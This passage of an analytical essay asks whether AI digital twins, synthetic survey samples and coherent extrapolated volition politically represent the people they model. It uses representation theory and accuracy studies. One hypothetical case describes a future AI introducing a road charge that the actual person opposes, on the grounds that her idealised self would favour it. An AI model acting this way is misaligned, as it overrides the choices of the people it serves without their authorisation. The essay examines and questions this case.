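# Whether being modelled by an AI counts as being politically represented

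## The claim that a person modelled by an AI has been represented

Political representation is the practice of speaking, deciding or standing for others in public affairs. Elected members of parliament do this, and lobbyists, charities and unions claim to do it without being elected. Some researchers have proposed that an artificial intelligence could also represent a citizen by holding a model of her and acting on it. Such a system might predict how she would vote on a tax, invent a respondent who shares her age and occupation, or work out what she would want if she knew far more than she does. Its designers often write that it "represents" her.

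People put up with decisions that go against them partly because their representatives helped make them. If running an AI model of someone counts as representing her, an official who has run it can tell her that she has already had her say. Below, "the modelled person" means the human being whose views, interests or idealised wishes the AI estimates, not the model.

### What an AI can model

A digital twin is an AI model built from one person's data to estimate that person's likely answers. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, made simple digital twins from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs of policies, drawn from a list of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred in each pair. They also reported their age, sex, location and political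 leaning. Six language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then predicted choices that the volunteers had made but the models had not seen. The work is part of a research programme called augmented democracy, which Gudiño-Rosero traces to a 2018 proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo. Voters today choose between parties' policy packages because hardly anyone has time to judge hundreds of separate measures. A software agent with data on a voter's preferences could evaluate the measures one by one.

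Modelling a social group's likely answers requires no data about any given member. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, by the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, tests language models on this task. In one example, the model is told that 70 per cent of young urban women in the United States found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and 40 per cent were neutral about bonds with fictional characters. It must then predict how the group's answers would divide on bonds with AI chatbots. The output is a set of percentages that doesn't show how any individual woman would answer.

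A synthetic sample goes a step further. It is a set of AI-generated respondents, built from group profiles, that someone consults in place of a public. Survey researchers also call the technique silicon sampling, a term that *synthetic respondents*, a reference note on the method, credits to Argyle and colleagues in 2023. The line between modelling individuals and modelling groups can blur in practice. As Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, explain, the polling company Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its American panel in depth and used the interviews to create agents. It then pools the agents' answers to approximate those of a random sample. The raw material is individual and the product is a crowd. (Gallup promises never to present the results as human responses.)

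An AI might also model what a person would want if she were better informed and had thought for longer, which no survey could confirm. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a future AI far more capable than people. He explained it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

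CEV does the same for everybody at once. The AI models human minds, in as much detail as it needs, and estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It acts where these idealised wishes agree and leaves other matters open. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing about something specific.

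### Why a place in the extrapolation base looks like a vote

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose wishes the AI idealises. Yudkowsky took it to be all the human beings alive at the time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition of the idea, defends that boundary against wider and narrower ones. It excludes other mammals and the dead, on the reasoning that living people's idealised selves can still decide to bring them in. It includes small children and uncontacted peoples who have never heard of AI, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes and because leaving out living people for being powerless would be a shabby way to treat them.

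The arrangement clearly resembles universal suffrage. Everyone alive is included, regardless of wealth or intelligence, and the programmers get no larger share than anyone else. Yudkowsky disliked giving wiser people more weight because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Arbital describes the arrangement as one in which "everyone gets an extrapolated vote".

A voter casts her own ballot, whereas the AI works out an extrapolated vote from what it knows about her, and she may never hear of it. Arbital marks the difference by putting an asterisk after "want", and often after "vote", when an idealised self is doing the wanting or voting, but the asterisk is easily lost in conversation. The AI also might not model any given person closely. Yudkowsky thought that a statistical estimate for humanity as a whole, with only crude guesses about individuals, might be enough, though he wanted to know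 that his own choices had played some part. Whether an idealised self can speak for the actual person is a separate dispute, and Yudkowsky himself wondered whether a person today would recognise a version of himself who had learned so much.

### Portraying someone and acting for someone

English uses "represent" for two relations that German distinguishes. German uses *darstellen* for portraying something, as a painting does, and *vertreten* for acting for someone, as a lawyer or a member of parliament does. Fossen argues in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that the two German verbs differ in meaning and that the relations they describe also differ in structure.

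In his example, a lawyer represents her client at a trial. This is a two-term relation between the lawyer and the client, *x represents y*. Her closing statement also represents the client to the jury as an innocent bystander. This is a three-term relation between the statement, the client, and the description "innocent bystander", *x represents y as z*.

Someone might object that acting for a person is only portrayal with the third term left unspoken. A lawyer who cross-examines a witness, for example, implies that her client has an interest in exposing that witness. Fossen grants the implied portrayal but attributes it to the particular act. Being somebody's lawyer is a role, and the role relates two parties whatever the lawyer is doing at the time. Fossen therefore holds that describing people's interests does not amount to claiming to be their representative, and that claiming the role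 is different from performing it. He also allows for what the represented do, such as disputing a portrayal or calling a representative to account.

Predicting a person accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing them. A prosecutor who has studied a defendant for a year may foresee every answer he will give, but she does not represent him. His own lawyer may misread him badly and still represent him until he dismisses her.

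A prediction of someone's views is a portrayal of her, for example as opposing a road charge, and it can be right or wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project uses "represent" in this sense when it scores models on how well they predict a group's answers. It then offers such scores as evidence for trusting models "as representatives", whether as personal agents or as proxies in public policy. The organisation also calls accuracy a prerequisite for delegating authority to an agent, which means that an accurate model has yet to be given that authority. Wording elsewhere in the field is often looser. Gudiño-Rosero describes twins as representing preferences and, a few lines later, describes the same twins as intermediaries that might work for citizens as their representatives.

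Using "represented" for both portraying a person and acting for them makes the claim look easier to establish than it is, because every gain in prediction then looks like a gain in representation. Developers can improve a portrait on their own, using more data and better models to raise its score without ever meeting the person. Acting for someone depends on dealings between the two parties, such as an appointment, an instruction, a complaint or a reply. Fossen's distinction would therefore hold even if the portraits were perfect, and current ones are not. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic samples replicate it poorly, and Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they model.

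Jarrett and colleagues (2025) deliberately go beyond portraying people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, they trained language agents to act for people who are trying to reach a consensus. On their definition, roughly, an agent represents a person if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have with the person. The proposal is serious, because the absent person seems to lose nothing if the result is the same. But the requirement weakens as the group grows. In an electorate of a million, one ballot almost never changes the result, so an agent that always voted against the person's views would nearly always pass. And in a group of any size, an agent that the person never authorised and would have rejected could meet the definition as well as one she had chosen.

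### Pitkin's four views of representation

Most modern discussion of what representing requires starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin looked at how people use the word "representation" and found four views behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out these views, along with the standard each implies for judging a representative.

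The formalistic view of representation has two parts, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the act or process that gives someone the right to act in another's name. Accountability is the represented person's power to demand reasons from a representative and to sanction or remove them. The view sets no standard of good conduct, so a lazy, ill-informed member of parliament who won a fair election and can be voted out still counts as a representative.

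Descriptive representation means standing for people by resembling them in looks, interests or experience. The more accurate the resemblance, the better the representation. Of the four views, this one is closest to what AI developers already measure, but it also has many supporters outside AI development. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* finds the same logic in proposals for deliberation by randomly chosen citizens, and suggests that engineers are likely to find that kind of democracy especially appealing.

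A symbolic representative stands for people as an emblem does, and is judged by how far they accept it. On this view, a model of a person therefore does not represent people until they accept it as standing for them, however good the model is.

Substantive representation means acting for people, in their interest and in response to them. Pitkin's closing definition of representing develops this view. Substantive representation is usually judged by how far the policies a representative advances serve the constituents' best interests, but theorists disagree about what those interests are. Some infer them from the preferences people express, while others appeal to an objective measure. The disagreement matters for AI because a digital twin predicts what a person would say, while CEV aims at something she may never have said.

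Pitkin never explained how the four views fit together. They can conflict (the Encyclopedia notes a tension between resemblance and accountability), so a model may do well under one view and badly under another even when both are applied correctly. Not everyone starts from Pitkin. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has argued that a person is a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one. If that account applies to software, a ministry that treats simulated residents as the voice of the real ones has largely made the simulations representatives, whatever the real residents think. But Rehfeld's theory covers only who functions as a representative, not whether they should.

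### Four cases

Suppose Ana is a 41-year-old night nurse who lives on the edge of a large city. She drives to work because no bus runs when her shift ends. The transport ministry wants to charge drivers for entering the centre.

*The synthetic sample.* The ministry skips its usual consultation and generates 2,000 respondents from census profiles. One is a 41-year-old woman who works in health care and lives in Ana's district. Nobody has used Ana's data, and the officials do not know that she exists. They put the plan to the sample, read the answers and adjust the charge.

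In a small trial described in *Filling the Empty Chair*, Blom (2025) worked with the municipality of Rotterdam to build talking AI personas, called "digital representatives", and brought them into policy discussions with civil servants. Turnout was 21 per cent in one part of the city and 60 per cent in another, and Blom wanted the discussions to include the views of residents the city seldom hears from. Personas built from long interviews kept some nuance and affected the discussion, but those built from ordinary municipal paperwork were inadequate. The civil servants worried that the technique would displace contact with actual residents.

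The charge goes to a referendum. A company has built a digital twin of Ana from her messages and old survey answers, and the electoral authority lets such twins vote on behalf of citizens who don't vote themselves. Ana doesn't vote, so her twin votes against the charge. She probably would have voted the same way, but she never asked it to vote.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a similar case in which an AI proxy learns a voter's preferences and need not consult her when her past behaviour makes her position clear. The voter authorises the proxy beforehand and can tell it when it has guessed wrong, whereas Ana neither authorised the AI that modelled her nor corrected it.

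*The instructed agent.* The city opens an online deliberation on the charge, and Ana appoints an AI to take part for her. It interviews her first. She can read and correct what it submits, and she can dismiss the AI.

A working counterpart to this case already exists. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which each user's agent keeps a written memory of the user's views, drafts an opinion for each deliberation, and ranks proposed statements of consensus. Users can edit all of this and can withdraw an opinion. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Low and colleagues contrast it with simulations whose subjects "have no way to see, sanction, or correct" them. Even so, the agents can join deliberations on their own schedule, and a user may be unaware of most of what her agent has contributed. A weekly email alerts her to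 one recent action that looks likely to misrepresent her.

*The extrapolated target.* Some decades later, a very powerful AI pursues CEV with every living person in its extrapolation base. It estimates that Ana would favour the charge if she had studied the evidence on air pollution and thought about it for years. Nearly everyone else's idealised self favours it too, so the AI introduces it. The actual Ana still opposes it. No such AI exists, but this is the only one of the cases in which the model is meant to differ from the person it models.

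The questions to put to each case are these.

- Does the model match Ana herself, or only people like her?
- Did she authorise it, or did some process with a claim to bind her do so?
- Can she find out what it did, demand reasons, correct it, refuse it or dismiss it?
- Does it act in her interest, and does it respond when she objects?
- If it follows an idealised Ana, what entitles that Ana to speak for this one?
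- How much can her inclusion change the outcome?
- Does inclusion give her civic standing, the status of a member whose voice and objections others must answer? Does it give her recognition, so that others treat her as a person of equal worth and not only as an object of knowledge or care?

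## Checking whether the model matches the person

A model can be right or wrong about Ana only if it models her in particular. The synthetic woman in the ministry's sample shares Ana's age, line of work and district, but so may dozens of real women, some of whom take the train to a day shift and would welcome the road charge. If the synthetic woman favours the charge and Ana opposes it, the sample isn't wrong about Ana, because it contains no prediction about her.

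Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, describe a thought experiment in which a set of predictions, one for each person, is shuffled so that each person gets somebody else's. The average answer and the spread of answers stay the same. A ministry that reads only the totals would not notice that each prediction is now attached to the wrong person.

CEV may leave the same gap if it relies on the statistical estimate that Yudkowsky thought might be enough. The AI might estimate that 78 to 82 per cent of humanity would agree and still be much less sure what any particular person would think. Likewise, if the true figure is 80 per cent, a random poll of about 1,500 people has a margin of error of two points either way, but the pollster learns nothing specific about anyone outside the poll. An AI with such an estimate has counted Ana in the total, much as a population forecast does,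 without working out what she would want.

The predicted ballot and the instructed agent both start from Ana's own data, so it is possible to check whether they match her. How closely they are likely to do so depends partly on how developers build such models.

### How developers build twins and synthetic respondents

The cheapest method is a persona prompt, in which a researcher gives a language model a short description of a person, tells it to answer as that person would, and asks it the survey questions. Bisbee and colleagues did this with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), using personas made up of demographic and political traits and asking about feelings towards social and political groups. The description can come from a real survey respondent or from a census table, but one that comes from a census table may not match any real person.

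A twin needs a much longer prompt. In 2024 Park and colleagues built agents of about 1,000 people from material that included two-hour interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions in four rounds, taking about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and demographics, and the resulting file on each person runs to about 128,000 characters. Each twin is an ordinary language model with one person's file in its prompt.

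Some developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's recorded answers. This changes the model itself, unlike a persona, which changes only the text the model processes.

Whichever of these methods a developer uses, it normally doesn't have the person's own answer to the question the model is being used to predict. The company behind Ana's twin, for example, wouldn't need to predict her opinion of this charge if it already knew it.

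### How researchers score the match

The simplest score is raw agreement, which is one minus the distance between the person's answer and the model's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, if Ana answers 5 and her model answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. For a yes-or-no question, the average score is the share of people whose answer the model got right.

People are inconsistent, so even an excellent twin will miss some answers. Many researchers therefore divide raw agreement by the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers. If people repeat themselves 80 per cent of the time and their twins match them 68 per cent of the time, the adjusted score is 68/80, or 85 per cent. Park and colleagues, who had people answer twice, two weeks apart, reported an adjusted score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of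 attitudes. Toubia and colleagues reported an adjusted score of 88 per cent, from a raw accuracy of 72 per cent.

Those figures are weak evidence of a close likeness, because a model that contains nothing about anyone can score just as well. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the road charge and 800 say yes. Guessing yes for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time. If the same people would give the same answer again 90 per cent of the time, the adjusted score is 89 per cent. Yet the guess is wrong about all 200 dissenters, and if the electoral authority counted these guesses as votes, the result would be unanimous.

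A model can predict the overall level of support correctly and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people support a proposal, and a model assigns yes to a random 80 per cent of the group and no to the rest. It predicts the level of support perfectly, but it matches only about 640 of the supporters and, by luck, 40 of the dissenters, so it is right about 68 per cent of individuals. Guessing yes for everyone would overstate support but be right about 80 per cent of individuals.

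For this reason, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares each language model with a crude predictor that uses only people's demographic traits and the answers of similar people. Another remedy is to calculate a correlation for each question across the people who answered it. The correlation is high when people who gave higher answers than others have twins that also answered higher than other twins. Guessing the same answer for everyone gets no credit, because the guess doesn't vary between people. Researchers can also calculate a correlation across questions for each person, as Park and colleagues did, but it is far easier for a model to do well on this measure, because it can do so just by predicting which questions most people agree with.

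All these scores require a real answer to compare with, and the extrapolated target has none. The closest thing to a check uses what Yudkowsky called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an idealised wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, so someone could test the wish by explaining it to her. At medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible. In both of these cases her first reaction is no evidence either way, because a wrong extrapolation might look to her just like a right one.

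### How well twins match individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest published test of twins. The team returned to people from the Twin-2K-500 project with 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies ranged from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and covered 1,784 people and 164 outcomes. The team preregistered the studies, publishing the outcomes and the scoring method in advance.

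The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Given only 14 demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full twin, so the remaining 500 or so answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modelled rose slightly, from 0.145 with demographics alone to about 0.20 with the full file. Peng and colleagues compare that to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins also resembled one another too much, relied on stereotypes and gave more rational answers than people do. Even their average answers were off, typically by about as much as the average from ten people picked at random would be.

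Ahn and colleagues worked out why twins with such weak correlations can have such respectable accuracy. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from the average:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{personal deviation}$$

They then compared published AI predictions with a baseline that predicts, for each person, the average of other people's answers. The comparison covered three datasets: the Peng and Toubia data, the American National Election Study (ANES), a survey of voters, and SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments. The baseline predicted answers better than the AI on all three.

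| Data | Accuracy of the AI (out of 100) | Accuracy of predicting the average | Variation in personal deviations that the AI's predictions explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, 2016 election | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, because guessing the average requires surveying real people first. But it makes the adjusted scores less impressive. On the Toubia data, guessing the average reaches 92.6 per cent of people's own consistency, while the twins reach 89.0 per cent. Park and colleagues' 85 per cent is the same type of score, but it has no such baseline for comparison. Their agents may have been better than later ones, since long interviews could provide more information than questionnaires. This is hard for outsiders to check because,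 as Peng and colleagues note, the data are not public and the interviews may have covered the same topics as the test questions.

Changes in people's answers from one month to the next explain only some of the missing part. Ahn and colleagues could test this because Toubia's participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Roughly 61 per cent of the variation in personal deviations was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander, and very little came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The twins recovered about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

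Two of their results are more favourable to twins. When they assigned each person's predictions to another participant in the same study, the small match with personal deviations practically vanished, so a twin does capture something of the particular person, though not much. Twins also did far better on politics than on most other subjects. On ten questions about whether people supported various policies, they recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific part, compared with less than a hundredth on the other questions. This matters for the predicted ballot, which asks about policies like these, but Ana's twin still misses about three quarters of what is distinctive in her views.

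Better technology may close the gap, but the obvious fixes haven't worked so far. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better in these tests than the older GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning made the predictions for Peng's studies almost as varied as people's real answers but less accurate about who held which view, much like the model above that assigns dissent at random. Using the same personal records, a simple statistical model did roughly two to three times better than the twins, but only after it had learned from other people's real answers to the question. The records therefore contain more information about people than the twins capture. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but Gupta's September 2026 report for *Science News* described no better results for the twins it covered.

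Ana would probably have voted as her twin did, but anyone could have guessed that a night nurse who drives to work was likely to oppose a charge on driving. To take credit for the match, a company would have to show that its twins also correctly predict the views of people who disagree with their neighbours.

### How well synthetic samples match groups

A synthetic sample faces an easier test because it doesn't need to get any individual right, and the results have been better. In a 2023 experiment, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic backstories of ANES respondents. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), its answers correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94. In consumer research, a method by Maier and colleagues reached about 90 per cent of the attainable correlation across 57 surveys.

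The model may have memorised the results in such successes, since many surveys are on the internet. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by making their predictions before the answers existed. They built simulated respondents from the profiles and answers of 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, one for each person, and registered predictions for 22 questions that were new in 2026. Then 1,161 residents answered those questions.

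The simulation was good at ranking questions by their average answer (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ordering) and by how much, and in which direction, residents of the city differed from those of the surrounding county (0.88). It did moderately well on differences between Black and White residents (0.68). It failed almost completely on differences between conservatives and liberals (0.08), but most questions concerned shops, windows and travel, on which ideology makes little difference. Even two random halves of the real respondents therefore agreed only at 0.35 on that ranking.

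A transport ministry would want the levels as well as the ranking. Most predicted averages were close, but one of the worst errors was about transport. The simulation predicted that residents walked a few times a week, but the residents reported walking a few times a month. Bafna and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose which questions to ask and still getting the answers from people.

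Simulations have done worse in tests where they replace a poll. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared synthetic surveys with its own and found a poor match overall and a worse one for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The polling firm Verasight got similar results, though it sells access to human respondents and so has an interest in the outcome. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that one twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found errors within 4 points for the whole population on common political questions, but errors for subgroups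 averaged 10 points and reached 30.

Elections are a cleaner test because a model can't have memorised the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls. (This measure counts large misses more heavily.) The polls were not very accurate either, and the gap of about two points is modest. But a Senate campaign generates a great deal of text and polling for a model to draw on. A new road charge in one city generates very little, which makes it more like the questions on which synthetic respondents did badly.

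A model can also match the totals for a population while misrepresenting groups within it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They trace two failures to how developers train these models. Text on the internet rarely identifies its author, so a model told to answer as a member of some group may produce what outsiders imagine that group thinks. Training also favours the most likely answer, which removes disagreements among the group's members. They found that changing how the models are prompted and sampled reduces both problems, and they are less concerned about using simulation in pilot studies than about using it to replace people.

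Later work has found several kinds of flattening. In Baltimore, the simulated answers varied only about 60 per cent as much as the real ones. Smith found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. These errors can occur together. If 55 per cent of nurses and 45 per cent of teachers oppose the charge, a model that gives each group its most likely answer will show all nurses against it and all teachers in favour.

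Elsewhere the models shrank the differences between groups or got them backwards. *Necessary for What?* (2026) gives an example from a study of national identity in which Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry matters for being truly American. Six of eleven language models reversed this difference. The models did worst on religion in one survey and ethnic origin in another, so some of the least accurate results were for people who had disclosed the most sensitive facts about themselves.

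People with unusual combinations of views may be missing from a synthetic sample altogether. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), all six models tested failed to reproduce some of the patterns of answers that real respondents gave. Ana may be one of these people. She worries about air pollution, say, and votes for parties that want fewer cars, but opposes this charge because of her shifts. A sample of 2,000 could get the overall level of support right without including anyone with her combination of views.

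### Whether a good likeness represents anyone

Descriptive representation, the view that representatives should resemble the people they represent, is much older than AI. John Adams wanted a legislature to be an exact portrait of the people in miniature.

Pitkin thought that descriptive representation captured something real but left out what political representatives do. A portrait can inform people about its subject, but it can't argue, bargain or vote for her. It also makes sense to hold someone to account only for what they have done, not for what they are like. An accurate likeness can even work against the person. A firm that wants the charge to pass could try fifty versions of a leaflet on Ana's twin and post Ana the one that weakens her objections most, and a more accurate twin would be more useful to the firm for this.

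The best reply to Pitkin comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010), he distinguishes two ways a representative's views can match those of the people represented. In responsive representation, the representative follows their views, so if Ana changes her mind, her representative has a reason to change position. In indicative representation, the representative's views are evidence of what Ana would think. A jury or a citizens' assembly drawn by lot can be representative in this second sense. In 2004 British Columbia selected 160 residents, largely at random, to study its voting system and recommend whether to change it. The members took no instructions from anyone, but if a fair cross-section of the province came to favour a new system after months of study, that was evidence that the rest of the province would have favoured it too.

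Resemblance matters here because the proxies go on to make a decision. Pettit therefore answers Pitkin by joining resemblance to a task. If this works for 160 residents, it might seem to work for 2,000 synthetic ones, provided their answers are good evidence of how the public would answer.

But the reasons for trusting a random sample of people don't apply to a synthetic one. Organisers select a random sample from the public, so its members' views are connected to the public's, and the likely error shrinks in a known way as the sample grows. Adding synthetic respondents doesn't reduce error in the same way, because all 2,000 come from one model and share its errors. The only ground for trusting them is that earlier synthetic answers matched those of real people on similar questions. For a novel road charge, officials could find out how far to trust the synthetic sample by asking some residents,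 but they could then use the residents' answers instead.

This argument rests on current evidence, and a long record of successful predictions made in advance, like those in Baltimore, would weaken it. Officials could then fairly say that a synthetic sample was indicative of the public, but not that it was indicative of Ana, since a sample can accurately reflect the public without including anyone who shares her view. Her twin is a better candidate, because its vote is meant to indicate hers, but it isn't responsive to her. If the city announces an exemption for night workers and Ana decides to support the charge, a twin built from last year's messages will keep voting against the charge until someone gives it new data.

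Suppose Ana's twin gives exactly the answer she would give to any question at any moment. She could no longer complain that the model had got her wrong, and officials could no longer claim they hadn't known what she thought. With twins of a random selection of residents, the ministry would learn as much as it would from polling those residents. The Pew Research Center grants that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people.

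Even a perfect match would not show whether Ana had agreed to any of this or whether the officials would give her answer any weight. The officials would also still choose the questions. Ana's twin would report that she wants a night bus if an official asked it about buses, but the ministry's questions are about the charge.

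## Checking whether the person authorised the model

Suppose Ana is looking for a flat, and a stranger who knows her tastes signs a lease in her name. She would have chosen the same flat and accepted the rent, but she owes the landlord nothing because she never authorised the stranger to sign. If she had given him a power of attorney, his signature would have bound her, even to a worse flat.

If Ana knows that someone predicts her wishes well, she may have a reason to authorise him, but she still has to do it. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, describes an office assistant who arranges meetings and orders furniture without permission. The employer can fairly feel wronged, even if she would later have asked for the same things. Slater then imagines an AI, Landru, that tracks the public's wishes and makes better laws than politicians did. The public gets the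 laws it would want but has not authorised them. This matters to Slater because autonomy includes making the decisions that shape one's life, as well as living under decisions one likes.

For readers who care less about autonomy than Slater does, the lease example supports the same point with less theory. If matching a person's wishes were enough to bind her, anyone who guessed her wishes correctly could spend her money.

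For Slater, a public's authorisation must be regular and informed. An occasional vote on whether to keep Landru would not be regular enough. An AI whose reasons nobody can explain cannot have informed authorisation, though citizens who understand an AI's reasons can explain them to others. Ana's instructed agent can meet both conditions, because she appoints it and can read what it submits. Its claim to speak for her weakens if she goes a year without checking on it.

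Authorisation doesn't always come from the individual. A member of parliament represents even people who voted for somebody else, because she won an election in which they could all vote. The electoral authority could similarly argue that the law authorised Ana's twin to vote. The law has long appointed people to make medical decisions for patients who have not chosen them.

### Relatives who decide for patients

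When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia, doctors ask a surrogate to decide on treatment. Some patients have named one in advance, and for the others, most American states use a ranked list of relatives. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement.

Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), the best-known review, pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the patients did no better than the rest. A more recent review of studies on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71 per cent, with the middle half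 of results between 64 and 75 per cent.

A crude rule can predict patients' treatment preferences as well as their surrogates can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. The rule uses no information about the individual patient's values. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained models on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. The models reached up to 70.6 per cent accuracy and were more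 accurate than the people's own partners.

A patient's husband gets his authority to decide for her from her appointment or from the law. He keeps it even if a neighbour guesses her wishes better, or the crude rule predicts them just as well. Accuracy still affects how well he does the job, and the poor results weaken a common defence of relying on relatives, that they know what the patient would want.

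The ethics paper *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a normative claim, that it is right to act on the answer. An algorithm can help with the first. Even if everyone accepts the normative claim, someone still has to decide who has the right to act.

Patients seem to want such algorithms mainly for advice. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9 per cent of 1,169 respondents supported using a predictor if they lost the capacity to decide. But only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow the prediction over their family's objection, and most wanted their family to receive it and decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced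 surrogates also liked the idea, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

The medical version of a digital twin is the "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own writings and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Ideally the patient would agree to the use of her data before losing capacity. Otherwise a surrogate might agree for her, or the developers might use only public material. Permission to use someone's data is much narrower than permission to decide for her. Ana might let a company read her messages to recommend films without expecting it to cast her vote. Earp and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and in most settings they want the tool to inform human surrogates.

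Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that relatives would learn much from a model of the patient. If her records show what she would want, people can read them. If they don't, the model can at best fall back on what similar people want. This argument may be too quick, since a model might combine many faint hints that no relative has time to find. But a relative would struggle to tell such a prediction from a plausible guess.

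The case for following a prediction is strongest when a patient has no relatives and left no instructions. Someone has to decide, and a law telling doctors to follow the prediction might be better than leaving them to guess. The doctors' authority would then come from the law, and they would use the prediction to determine what to do.

Ana's situation is different. The law appoints a surrogate because the patient can't decide and treatment is often urgent, and the patient had a chance to name somebody else. Ana is conscious and able to vote, but has not voted. If she stayed at home on purpose, a twin that votes for her overrides a choice she was entitled to make. A parliament could still pass a law that made the twin's ballot valid, but the ballot's authority would come from the state. An official could not truthfully tell Ana that she had voted, though that claim would be easier to defend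 if she had registered the twin herself before the referendum.

### The argument that Ana would have agreed

The extrapolated target has a harder case to answer, because the actual Ana opposes the road charge. Its defender might argue as follows.

1. If Ana knew the evidence and had thought about it for years, she would agree to let the AI introduce the charge.
2. What a person would agree to if she were well informed binds her as much as what she actually agrees to.
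3. Ana is therefore bound by the charge.

The first step already requires more than the AI's estimate that an idealised Ana would favour the charge, because people can favour a policy and reject the way it comes about. Someone who wants higher taxes, for example, may oppose a general who seizes power to raise them. The AI would also have to estimate what Ana would think of being governed by an AI.

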